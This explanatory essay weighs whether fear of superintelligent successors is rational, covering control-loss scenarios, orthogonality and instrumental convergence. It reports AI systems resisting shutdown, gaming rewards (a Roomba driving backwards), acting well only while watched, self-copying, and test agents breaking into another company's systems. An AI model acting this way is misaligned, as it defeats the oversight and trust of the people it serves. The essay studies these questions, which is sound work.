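# Is fear of losing control to superintelligent successors rational, or a failure to accept superhuman intelligence?

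## What is being disputed, and by whom?

A superintelligent AI would outperform people at nearly every kind of thinking, and some researchers expect such systems to take control from humans. People who share that forecast can still disagree about whether to fear it. In September 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the computer scientist who won the 2024 Turing Award and helped to found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial, error and reward. Both men think that AI, or humans augmented by AI, will eventually succeed ordinary humans. Sutton thinks people should be proud of this, while Patel worries about so much power passing so fast to entities that nobody fully understands.

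Two arguments support the relaxed view. The denial argument is that fearful people don't take superintelligence seriously, because they say the machine will be wiser than they are and then picture a fool or a villain. The generations argument is that AIs are humanity's descendants, and that the fear is the resentment the old have always felt towards the young. Both arguments depend on words that writers use in different senses.

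### Superintelligence, alignment and control

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly outperforms humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, uses nearly the same definition in its petition to halt the development of superintelligence, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (September 2026). MIT professor Max Tegmark suggested to CBS that people imagine a cluster of AIs that together are smarter than all eight billion humans. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess does not meet the definition, nor would one that wrote better code than any programmer but could not run a shop.

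A successor is an AI, or a population of AIs, that takes over from humans the power to decide what happens. A superintelligence that only answered questions might not be a successor, but a very large number of middling systems could succeed us just by making most of the decisions.

Alignment means making an AI's goals and conduct fit what its makers, or people in general, want. It can fail without any ill intent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that scientists largely do not know what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if they have any,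 so alignment research in practice concentrates on behaviour.

Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer direct, correct or stop the systems that shape their future. Official definitions differ, mostly over whether the loss has to be permanent. The Singapore Consensus refers to AI systems outside human control with "no clear path to regaining control", and Bengio and colleagues to cases where regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares such definitions and finds that the one in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply irreversibility. The paper proposes grading cases by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). The mildest grade, "deviation", causes some harm but is fairly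 easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and can be contained only with a costly effort. "Strict" loss of control is the most extreme grade, and the paper's example is human extinction. Two people who both say they fear losing control may therefore have very different outcomes in mind.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even authors who write at length about losing control tend not to define it. Their paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, humans could lose control without any AI gaining it, because enough disruption could stop them from reliably achieving their goals. People might also keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling the AIs.

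### Seizure, drift and handover

Humans could lose control in three ways, and a reason to fear one of them may be no reason to fear the others.

In a sudden seizure, AI systems defeat the measures that hold them back. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for this. The systems need capabilities such as deceiving overseers, planning over long periods and copying themselves to new hardware. They also need a tendency to use those capabilities against human intentions, which could come from misalignment or from a person's instructions. And someone must have deployed them where they have enough access to cause harm.

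*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control gradually without any AI betraying them or wanting power. It observes that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they cannot run without them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has taken about 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, firms that kept humans in charge would lose to firms that did not, money would stop flowing mainly to workers, and a state that lived off taxes on AI profits would have little reason to listen to its citizens. People might stay rich but decide less and less, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, or they might be outbid for land and energy, which it calls absolute disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points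 out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress, and it disputes the mechanisms in two of them, including Kulveit and colleagues'. Stix and colleagues left this kind of disempowerment off their scale because it is so uncertain.

In a voluntary handover, people deliberately give power away. The Singapore Consensus warns that humans could choose to release highly autonomous systems, and cites two projects, Conway and Moltbook, as evidence that agents can already pursue goals fairly independently, even earning cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. The motive need not be malicious. Bengio and colleagues mention people who believe that less human control over AI would be good, and people who grow attached to AI systems and want to lift the restrictions on them for ethical reasons. Such a handover may be voluntary only for the people who carry it out. A dozen engineers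 could release a system without giving the rest of humanity a say. Sutton himself told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people, and called this a very important point.

### The denial argument, step by step

No single author seems to have written out the whole argument that fearing a superintelligence amounts to denying that it would be one. Pieced together from writers who each give part of it, it goes roughly like this:

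1. A superintelligence would judge better than humans do on nearly any matter, including how to run the world.
2. Anyone who accepts that another mind judges better on some matter will, if consistent, defer to it on that matter.
3. People who fear superintelligence do not intend to defer. They want to keep the power to overrule it, alter it or switch it off.
4. So they do not really accept that it would judge better.

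A patient who calls her surgeon the best in the world and then insists on holding the scalpel invites the same suspicion.

The conclusion is about what fearful people believe, and it leaves open whether a superintelligence would be dangerous. The argument is reassuring only if we also assume that the machine would judge better, in a sense that makes deferring to it sensible. The argument has three versions, each with a different sense of "better."

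One version of the argument holds that a superintelligence's better judgment would keep it from blundering. On this view, only a stupid machine would ruin everyone by following a badly worded instruction to the letter, and a superintelligence is by definition not stupid.

In another version, critics accuse people who fear superintelligence of using "intelligence" in two senses. The argument that a brilliant machine could have an appalling goal uses the word to mean only skill at getting things done. But the argument that the machine could outwit all of humanity relies on a much richer sense, which might well include the ability to reconsider its goals.

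The most ambitious argument against this fear is that a mind that understood everything better than we do would also understand right and wrong better, and would act accordingly. If so, what looks to us like a catastrophe might be an improvement we are too limited to appreciate.

Many people accused of failing to accept superhuman intelligence would answer that their argument starts by accepting it. *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (AI Impacts, 2024), by Katja Grace and two co-authors, derives the danger from AI's superior judgement. In its account, AI systems become much better than humans at making decisions, so people hand most decisions to them. The systems can also take decisions that nobody handed over, because they are good at manipulating situations. Humans then lose control of the future, which turns out badly by human values. The paper quotes the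 AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who compares humanity to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company, has no adult allies and must hire someone to run it. The applicants can all seem reasonable in an interview, and the child has hardly any way to tell which of them has his interests at heart. The paper also records a counterargument, that owning software far better than oneself at some task does not generally seem to disempower anyone.

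The child in that story accepts that adults know more about running companies, but he has no reason to think that a particular adult will use that knowledge on his behalf. So the disagreement seems to be mostly about step 2, whether superior judgement is enough to earn deference. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) collected more than thirty statements of the field's central problem, the "control problem", and condensed them into the question of how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. That question assumes that superior judgement is not enough, and someone convinced by the denial argument would want to know why humanity should stay in control at all.

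### The generations argument

The generations argument is that AIs are humanity's descendants, that every generation gives way to one whose values would have upset its grandparents, and that we should accept the rise of AIs as well as we would want our own ancestors to have accepted us. The economist Robin Hanson defends a version of it. The argument does not depend on AIs being more intelligent than we are.

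In his conversation with Patel, Sutton comes close to saying that the fear is a failure to accept superhuman intelligence. He said people can regard AIs as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or decide that they are "not us" and be horrified. This feels to him like a choice, though he was puzzled that anyone could hold a mere choice so strongly. He also warned against feeling entitled to have things always go humans' way because they were here first. Patel replied that kinship does not settle much, since the Nazis were human too, and anyone who learned that the next generation would be Nazis would be alarmed at handing power to them.

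A person can accept either argument, and so think the fear is confused, without being a successionist. Successionists hold that AI should, or may rightly, replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence.

### Four questions that run together

Sutton and Patel shift between four questions in about ten minutes of talk: what will happen, why people are afraid, whether the outcome would be bad, and what to do about it. Much of the wider debate shifts between the same questions.

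Patel accepts all of Sutton's four-part argument that succession is inevitable. That argument concerns what will happen, and very little follows from it for the other three questions. Patel compared his position to that of a Russian in the 1900s who agrees that the tsar is governing badly and that change must come, but wants to know what kind of change before supporting it.

The denial argument and the remark about entitlement are about why people are afraid. Such an explanation can be correct without showing whether the danger is real. For example, someone may be afraid to board a plane because of a film he saw as a child, and the plane may also have a cracked wing.

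The disputants use different standards to judge whether the outcome would be bad. AI Impacts measures it by human values. Sutton asks his listeners to set aside the human point of view and take that of the universe, from which he sees the arrival of designed minds as the last of four great stages, after dust and stars, planets, and life. Some people also fear what would happen if the makers kept control of the machines. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, wrote in a post quoted by CBS News that if the companies did manage to control their superintelligences, the result would be an unprecedented concentration of power in "a tiny handful of people".

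Proposals for what to do range from prohibition to something like parenting. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Patel would try to give AIs robust values such as honesty, much as parents teach their children values but shouldn't plan their careers. Sutton thinks it is rather aggressive to insist that the future evolve as one wants, and would prefer that people focus on their families and their own local goals.

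### From Butler to Minsky

The dispute predates modern AI. In *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863, Samuel Butler wrote that people were creating their own successors. He predicted that these machines would surpass humans in power and self-control, feel no greed or jealousy, and treat humans as kindly as humans treat horses and dogs. He then called for the immediate destruction of every machine. The letter contains both sides of the present dispute, though Butler was a satirist and it is hard to tell how much of either he meant.

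In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk of about 1951 for a BBC radio discussion programme, Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes this passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that in it Turing cited *Erewhon*, the novel that grew out of Butler's letter. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion", and would be the last invention humans need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. A Gizmodo article points out that people who quote this argument usually omit both the proviso and Good's opening sentence, in which he wrote that human survival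 depends on building such a machine early.

The family metaphor became dominant with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), he expected intelligent machines to seek their own fortunes, as human children do, while humanity, their aged parent, faded away. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, titled a 1994 *Scientific American* article "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?" and answered that they would, but that they would be our children.

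### Where AI stands in late 2026

Nobody has built a superintelligence. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents still consistently failed at longer tasks and lacked the sustained autonomy that a loss of control would require, although the length of task they could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The first part of that judgement is already dated. In May 2026 METR, which tests how long a task AI systems can complete on their own, reported in "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR's present tests cannot reliably measure beyond that length. In July the Singapore Consensus described AI behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical challenge for safety testing, and reported that leading developers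 increasingly use AI to oversee their AI. The same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. CBS News reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and that Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher still at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS that today's systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects AI to take years, if not decades, to match human skills across the board. The AI Futures Project estimates that superintelligence could arrive within one to ten years.

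## Would a superintelligence be too intelligent to make the mistakes people fear?

The best-known story about a superintelligence going wrong is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about a company that makes paperclips. The political commentator Richard Hanania retells it in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* The company builds a machine that is more intelligent than any human and can improve its own intelligence, and gives it the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The executives hope to make two million a year instead of one million, but the machine starts turning everything within reach into paperclips, including the executives. It kills them because their atoms can be made into paperclips and they might try to switch it off, not because it hates them.

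The paperclip story uses a deliberately silly goal to illustrate what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal (a goal the agent has for its own sake). But many readers think the story is about a brilliant machine making a very stupid mistake, and they conclude that the people who tell it haven't thought about what "brilliant" means.

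The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), calls such scenarios self-refuting. He lists others, such as an AI that floods a town because it was told to maintain the water level behind a dam. Another, told to maximise happiness, puts everyone on a dopamine drip, or covers the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces because it learned about happiness from photographs of people smiling. Pinker argues that these scenarios require engineers gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require an AI that can rewire brains but is so "imbecilic" that it misunderstands a simple request. In his view, engineers could not forget to install the ability to balance conflicting goals or to work out what a speaker means, because those abilities are what intelligence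 is.

Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, criticizes an example from computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent climate controller has to bring carbon dioxide back to preindustrial levels and decides to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell objects that this machine is supposed to surpass us in general wisdom but lacks ordinary common sense. She doubts that anyone could insert an objective into a generally intelligent machine. She thinks its objectives would develop along with the rest of its intelligence, through its life in human society, and that the "common sense, values and social judgment" that general intelligence requires would temper how it pursued them. She says she can't prove this.

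According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, Mitchell later argued on a podcast with Russell that a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to do some simple task would not deserve to be called superhumanly intelligent. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, similarly summarises her position in a later public debate as the view that a superintelligence would be smart enough to understand what we really want.

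### Knowing what people want, and wanting it

The usual reply is that a machine could understand exactly what its makers wanted and still have no inclination to do it.

A swindler who telephones an old woman and pretends to be her grandson has to understand her very well. He knows that she would do anything to keep the boy safe, that she would be ashamed to seem suspicious of him, and that she will ring the bank unless she has a reason not to. He also knows that she would prefer to keep her savings. He uses his knowledge of her wishes to defeat them, and if he were cleverer, she would be in more trouble.

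Contraception is another example. Natural selection favoured those of our ancestors who left the most descendants, and they passed on appetites, such as lust, that tended to produce children. People now understand this process quite well, but hardly anyone concludes that they should have as many children as they can. Couples who use contraception know what evolution selected them for but want something else, so they aren't making a mistake about biology.

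The comparison with evolution is limited. Natural selection has no intentions, so people who use contraception aren't disobeying anyone, and there was no engineer to notice the pill and adjust us. But the example does show that a mind can understand the process that formed it without adopting that process's measure of success. A commenter on *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* gives the example of someone who discovers that his parents wanted him to have different desires, but keeps the ones he has.

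Russell argues in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that a superintelligent machine may well be aware of the problems it causes for people. But if its makers left the things people care about out of its objective, it won't count harm to them as a problem. He is replying to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals without understanding the problems it was causing for people. To show that greater skill doesn't change an objective, Russell gives the example of a self-driving car, which does not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 when it becomes a better driver.

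The same reply applies to the two abilities that Pinker identifies with intelligence. The ability to balance conflicting goals helps only with goals that the machine has. A dam controller whose only goal is to maintain the water level has no conflict to resolve, even if it can predict how many people will drown. The ability to interpret a speaker lets the machine understand what we meant, but it can understand this without having the goal of doing it. Pinker supplies the premise for this reply earlier in the same essay, where he argues that intelligent machines need not want to dominate us. He writes that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence", and that would include the goal of pleasing their makers.

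Mitchell's version is harder to answer because she denies that general intelligence can be separated from human values. The swindler is a difficulty for her, since he has plenty of common sense and social judgment. "Common sense" can mean knowing that people mind being robbed or caring that they do, and he only knows it. She might reply that even a swindler has recognisably human values, since he wants money for ordinary reasons and is probably fond of somebody. If she is right that general intelligence has to develop within a human society, goals like the paperclip maximiser's become much less likely. Callous or selfish goals do not, since human societies produce plenty of people who have them.

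### Did Bostrom assume that the machine would misunderstand?

Much of this disagreement is about what people who fear superintelligence claim. Hanania describes the paperclip machine as one that "lacks common sense". In a column for Quanta Magazine, Mitchell wrote that alignment researchers see an existential risk in machines' "inability to discern what we really want them to do". If that were the whole worry, critics could fairly answer that a superintelligence would be able to discern what we want.

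Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made the fear famous, with examples that sound like stories about genies. He uses the term "perverse instantiation" for cases in which an AI does what its programmers asked in a destructive way that they didn't foresee. If its goal is to make us smile, it might paralyse our faces into a permanent grin. John Danaher, writing for the IEET, an institute for technology ethics, follows Bostrom through attempts to patch this goal, each of which leaves the AI another shortcut. If the programmers forbade it to interfere directly with facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they changed the goal to making us happy, it could put electrodes in our pleasure centres.

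But Bostrom considers the objection that such an intelligent machine would know what we meant. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of his chapter, he answers that the AI does know, but its goal is to make us smile, not to do what we meant when we programmed that goal. So Bostrom conceded the point about understanding five years before Pinker and Mitchell pressed it in the essays above.

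Readers still disagree about whether Bostrom assumed an AI would misunderstand what we meant, and those who think he did have some reason to. In the book, he imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and so needs a utility function (a formula that scores possible outcomes) that captures what happiness is. As these readers understand him, the programmer has to write this formula while the AI is still too simple to understand happiness, because a more advanced AI might resist having its goal changed. The AI would then understand what we meant only after it was too late to change its goal easily. Today's language models can already discuss happiness sensibly without being superintelligent, which seems to remove part of the difficulty. Engineers could try to train a system to pursue a concept it already has, but they would still have to make it pursue that concept rather than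 something that usually accompanies it, such as smiles or praise from whoever is grading its answers.

### What remains of the objection

Pinker and Mitchell refute the story of the literal-minded genie, which tries to grant our wishes but ruins us because it misunderstands them. If a machine's final goal is to do what people mean, more intelligence should make such accidents rarer. The machine would know that someone who asks for a quiet house doesn't want the children gone, and it could ask if it were unsure.

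The objection doesn't address systems that learned the wrong goals in training. Mitchell's column for Quanta Magazine describes a programmer who wanted his Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to stop bumping into the furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper, and the Roomba started driving backwards. A far more intelligent robot trained with the same rewards might understand that he wanted to protect his furniture, but the rewards would still favour driving backwards. Its understanding might only give it the idea of driving forwards while he was watching. Similarly, the coin-collecting agent went to the old spot after researchers moved the coin. If it became far more intelligent without further training, it could work out that they had wanted it to fetch the coin, but nothing in its training would have given it that goal.

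In some versions of the paperclip story, training leaves the system with a peculiar goal that its makers did not choose and don't know about. Nobody asked for paperclips, so there is no instruction for the system to misinterpret, however literal-minded or subtle it is.

This also weakens Pinker's point about testing. Tests are good at catching a machine that misunderstands, because its blunders are visible, but less good at catching one that knows what the testers hope to see and has its own reasons to show it. Pinker trusts the safety culture of advanced societies, where rates of death in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. Russell replies that the same culture produced Chernobyl. He adds that a working safety culture consists of people pointing out how things might fail and preventing those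 failures, which he takes himself to be doing.

### Who doubts that the machine would be superior?

Several common reasons for not fearing a superintelligence depend on it being less formidable than fearful people suppose, even though the denial argument is that fearful people don't take superintelligence seriously.

Russell says AI researchers' most common response to the danger is probably that we can always switch the machine off. But he argues that a superintelligent machine would have thought of that too. Even if it didn't fear death, it would have reason to take precautions, because it can't achieve any objective once it is off. Relying on the off switch therefore assumes that we can outwit the machine, which Russell compares to planning to beat AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best Go players, by just putting stones on the right squares.

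Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, makes a more careful version of the argument. In an interview with The Hub (2023), he said that no machine would become superintelligent the instant someone turned it on. Engineers would begin with systems considerably less intelligent than humans, in a sandbox where they could turn them off, and gradually make them smarter. If they found they couldn't make such systems safe, they wouldn't build them. This doesn't underrate superintelligence, because engineers would turn off the unsafe systems before any became superintelligent. But it assumes that what engineers learn from the weaker systems will hold for the stronger ones, and that everyone will stop when they should.

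Other sceptics do doubt how powerful such a machine would be. Pinker says that without human cooperation a power-hungry AI would be an "impotent brain in a vat", because it would need people to build its processors and connect it to the world. He also thinks knowledge comes from testing explanations against reality, which can go only as fast as events unfold, so thinking faster would not make an AI omniscient.

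Mitchell suspects that superintelligence without humanlike limitations is a myth, because emotions and "irrational" biases may be part of what makes general intelligence possible. She cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not", because our neurons perform elaborate calculations but we can't use them to add up a grocery bill. She also told The Hub that complex societies have layers of protection against any sudden shock.

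Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than we do. By Kelly's reasoning, we therefore couldn't be called smarter than chimpanzees, but they still survive only because we allow it.

### Does intelligence have diminishing returns?

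Hanania has a more general reason to doubt the machine's power. He thinks that for most problems, extra intelligence brings very little beyond some point. Some problems are too easy for it to matter. Once a person understands that five times five is twenty-five, becoming a genius won't help him understand it better. Other problems are too hard. Someone with an IQ of 120 will probably have more sensible ideas about bringing democracy to China than someone with an IQ of 80, but Hanania isn't sure that an IQ of 160 would improve on 120. And he thinks no amount of intelligence, at least on the scales we are used to, could get Xi Jinping to resign, move to America and dream of playing professional football. He argues that we overrate intelligence because we focus on the narrow band of tasks that some people can do and others can't.

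Hanania thinks taking over the world is probably too hard even for a superintelligence. Computers mastered chess by playing enormous numbers of games against themselves, which worked because a simulated game of chess is a real one. A machine that simulated human society would have to check its model against reality, and that would require some of the control it was trying to get. Complexity also grows faster than size. A party of three people contains three pairs who might get on or quarrel, and a party of six contains fifteen. Even if the machine had no master plan and just outmanoeuvred whoever was in its way at each step, beginning with the engineers who could turn it off, its opponents would get harder to beat as it went from a company to a state to the world. The delay would also give humans time to adapt and to build rival AIs.

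Hanania calls himself a complete novice on AI and says he has low confidence in the argument. One of his readers objected that a machine might not need to understand politics, because it could engineer a lethal disease and offer a vaccine that made people blind. That plan needs laboratories and people to run them, so Pinker's brain-in-a-vat argument partly applies to it. But the example shows that conquest need not involve predicting the whole of society.

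A weakness in the argument is that its examples of diminishing returns come from within the human range. The difference between an IQ of 120 and one of 160 may tell us little about the difference between humans and a superintelligence. Hanania himself mentions a larger gap in his essay, between apes that dominate a few square miles of forest and humans who have been to the moon, where the returns to intelligence were enormous. In a later exchange with Pinker, he wondered whether intelligence lies on a single scale that runs across species and machines. If it doesn't, describing a machine as having an IQ of 1,000 means very little, but it is also unclear what measure of intelligence the claim of diminishing returns relies on.

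His argument also applies mainly to a machine that has to seize power. If people lose control gradually instead, the AI only has to keep doing better than the people it replaces, which doesn't require a model of the world good enough to conquer it.

Hanania ends by supposing that the paperclip maximiser would recognise all these obstacles, give up on world domination and settle for making the company more efficient, which is what its creators wanted. That machine behaves well because it is weak, and its only goal is still to make paperclips. If it became more capable, or if people came to depend on it more, it would have reason to reconsider taking over.

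It is reasonable to doubt how much power intelligence brings, and experience with more capable systems could show who is right. People sometimes combine this doubt with Pinker's objection that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to know better, and that we could manage one that wasn't. The first half fails because a machine might know better and not care. The second half depends on the machine being less superior than the fearful expect, so anyone who relies on it can't also accuse them of refusing to accept the machine's superiority.

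## Does the case for danger use "intelligence" in two senses?

If a machine might know better and not care, then a mind can be brilliant about everything and still have a terrible goal. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, suspect that this sounds plausible only because "intelligence" changes its meaning halfway through the argument. Their paper, which appeared in the philosophy journal *Ratio*, is probably the most careful academic version of the denial argument. They reconstruct the usual case for danger like this:

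1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, which could include human extinction.

Premise 2 is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis without his qualification "more or less". The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes of a graph. The thesis is that an agent could sit at almost any point on that graph. It is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely they are.

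Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but in different senses of "intelligence". Premise 1 uses the broad sense, which they call general intelligence, in which a superintelligence outperforms humans at virtually everything. People can ask whether their goals are worth having, so Müller and Cannon expect a mind with more general intelligence to be able to do so too. Bostrom explains premise 2 using "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at finding the means to an end, whatever the end is. Müller and Cannon call this instrumental intelligence. A chess program can have more and more of it without ever considering whether winning matters.

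If "intelligence" means different things in the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow from them. In the same way, banks lend money and rivers have banks, but it doesn't follow that rivers have something that lends money.

### Can one sense do both jobs?

Müller and Cannon try to save the argument by using "intelligence" in the same sense in both premises. If it means general intelligence, premise 2 becomes the claim that a mind able to examine its goals could still have any goal. They find this hard to believe, because humans examine their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could wonder whether this was a good way to spend a life and then stop counting.

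If "intelligence" in the premises means instrumental intelligence, premise 1 looks doubtful. Programs already play Go far better than any human, and they threaten nobody, because they know nothing about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to think about more than Go and realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow his orders, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They argue that a program that could think like the general could also think that some things are more important than winning at Go. In the usual story, the machine works out that killing all humans would improve its chances but never considers ethics, and they see no reason why it wouldn't.

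They don't conclude that AI is safe. They think AI with only instrumental intelligence could do great damage if people designed or used it badly, and they admit that they could be wrong about the argument.

### A machine that examines its goal and keeps it

Müller and Cannon had listed four ways in which a superintelligence might keep a terrible goal. The mathematician Olle Häggström assessed each one in a reply two months after their paper appeared, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). The first is that the machine might be unable to reflect on its goals, which he rejects because a superintelligence can think about anything that people can. The second is that it might revise its goals but fail to act on the new ones, which he rejects because an AI's goals are whatever it acts to achieve. The third is that it might be able to reflect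 but not do so, and he thinks nobody knows how often that would happen. The fourth is that it would reflect and change nothing, which he thinks we should usually expect.

Suppose a superintelligent machine has the final goal of winning as many games of Go as possible, and it considers whether to devote itself to curing malaria instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and because it hasn't changed its goal yet, that standard is the number of games it will win. It predicts that it will win ten million more games if it keeps its goal and a few hundred if it switches, so it keeps its goal. It may understand malaria better than any doctor, and it hasn't made a mistake in its reasoning.

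The same reasoning would occasionally lead a machine to change its goal. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The captor will destroy the maximiser and every paperclip in reach if it refuses, but will build and maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it obeys. The maximiser gives up its goal because doing so produces the most paperclips.

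Häggström also answers the complaint that the machine can have some thoughts but not others. He says it can consider any thoughts that we can, but may not come to believe them. More intelligence makes a mind less likely to believe, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese. Similarly, if the Go machine takes "better" to mean "leads to more wins", it will deny that keeping a promise is better than breaking one when both lead to the same number of wins.

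This last step is a little too quick, since Müller and Cannon presumably meant better in general, not better for winning at Go. Häggström concedes that his reply would fail if there were moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and obey. He also admits to assuming that a machine can have a stable final goal, which is part of what he is trying to defend.

His argument gets some support from the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about, and treats them as a random draw from all possible desires. In one example, Sia can keep her desires and then choose between two outcomes, *a* and *b*, or she can adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. She could end up with *a* and her old desires, *b* and her old desires, or *a* and new desires. If each is equally likely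 to be the one she now likes best, she will keep her desires two times out of three. Gallow expects a similar bias in many other decisions, though not all.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disagrees, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. A machine that no longer cares about Go isn't failing by its own standards when it stops playing. But the machine in the example decides while it still cares, and it can foresee the games it would lose.

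### What Müller and Cannon would need to add

People don't seem much like the Go machine, because they appear to outgrow goals by thinking about them. A man who has spent thirty years getting rich may notice that his daughter hardly knows him, and sell the business. But he judged the money by his love for his daughter, which he had all along. Another man might think about his life for just as long, find nothing he cares about more than the business, and keep working.

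People sometimes come to care about something that meant nothing to them before. A man who never liked animals can become devoted to a dog, though usually because he lives with it and not because someone gave him a good argument. So the fact that people's goals change doesn't show that intelligence alone caused the change.

Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with a way to picture the disagreement. As a mind reflects, its goal moves through the space of possible goals. The goal could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if every sufficiently intelligent mind would arrive at the same morality. There could also be a handful of places to settle, in which case engineers would have to start the machine near a good one.

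Müller and Cannon's argument works only if there are few goals on which reflection can settle, and those goals are good for us. Being able to change its goals doesn't make a general intelligence safe, because a machine with a harmless goal could change it for a worse one. When readers raised this in an online discussion, the reply was that one might say the paper assumes that the results of reflection are not random. A reader answered that AIs might converge, not randomly, on the view that humans are evil beings who have enslaved them. Müller and Cannon acknowledged that they had no theory of how a mind judges its goals, or of whether some goal must stay fixed for it to judge anything. They said they were testing the best-known argument for the risk, not trying to prove that there is no risk.

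Another reader brought up AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that would need far more computation than the universe could supply. AIXI pursues a fixed goal with superhuman skill, so it looks like a counterexample. Müller and Cannon replied that AIXI can't reason about its goal at all, so it isn't evidence about minds that can. That reply is fair, but it makes it harder to maintain that a mind must be able to question its goals before it can be dangerous. They told a different reader that they expected a purely instrumental intelligence to be very limited.

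### Why a machine might seek power without wanting it

Pinker's point that intelligence does not imply a will to dominate is another reason to think a purely instrumental intelligence would be harmless. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* similarly argues that people who expect AI to resist being turned off are treating it too much like an evolved organism. Properly designed AI systems have conditional goals under outside control, so they need not develop ambitions for dominance or survival.

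The standard reply is the thesis of instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. Bostrom's examples include staying in operation, keeping one's goals, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources. Suppose a machine's only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It could calculate more digits with more computers, and people might turn it off or want the computers for something else. It could therefore decide to take power from people even if it didn't value power for its own sake.

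So even if Pinker is right that intelligence brings no will to dominate, the machine could still try to dominate us. The reply also applies to Müller and Cannon's doubt about instrumental intelligence. The Go machine has to think about the world beyond the board before it becomes dangerous, but doing so doesn't by itself give it a reason to care about anything except Go.

If a machine were designed to stop when told to, and stopping did not set back its goals, it would have no such reason to resist. Human Progress' argument depends on the machine being "properly designed", and people who fear superintelligence doubt that engineers will know how to design one that way.

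### Useful, pursued, and pursued at any cost

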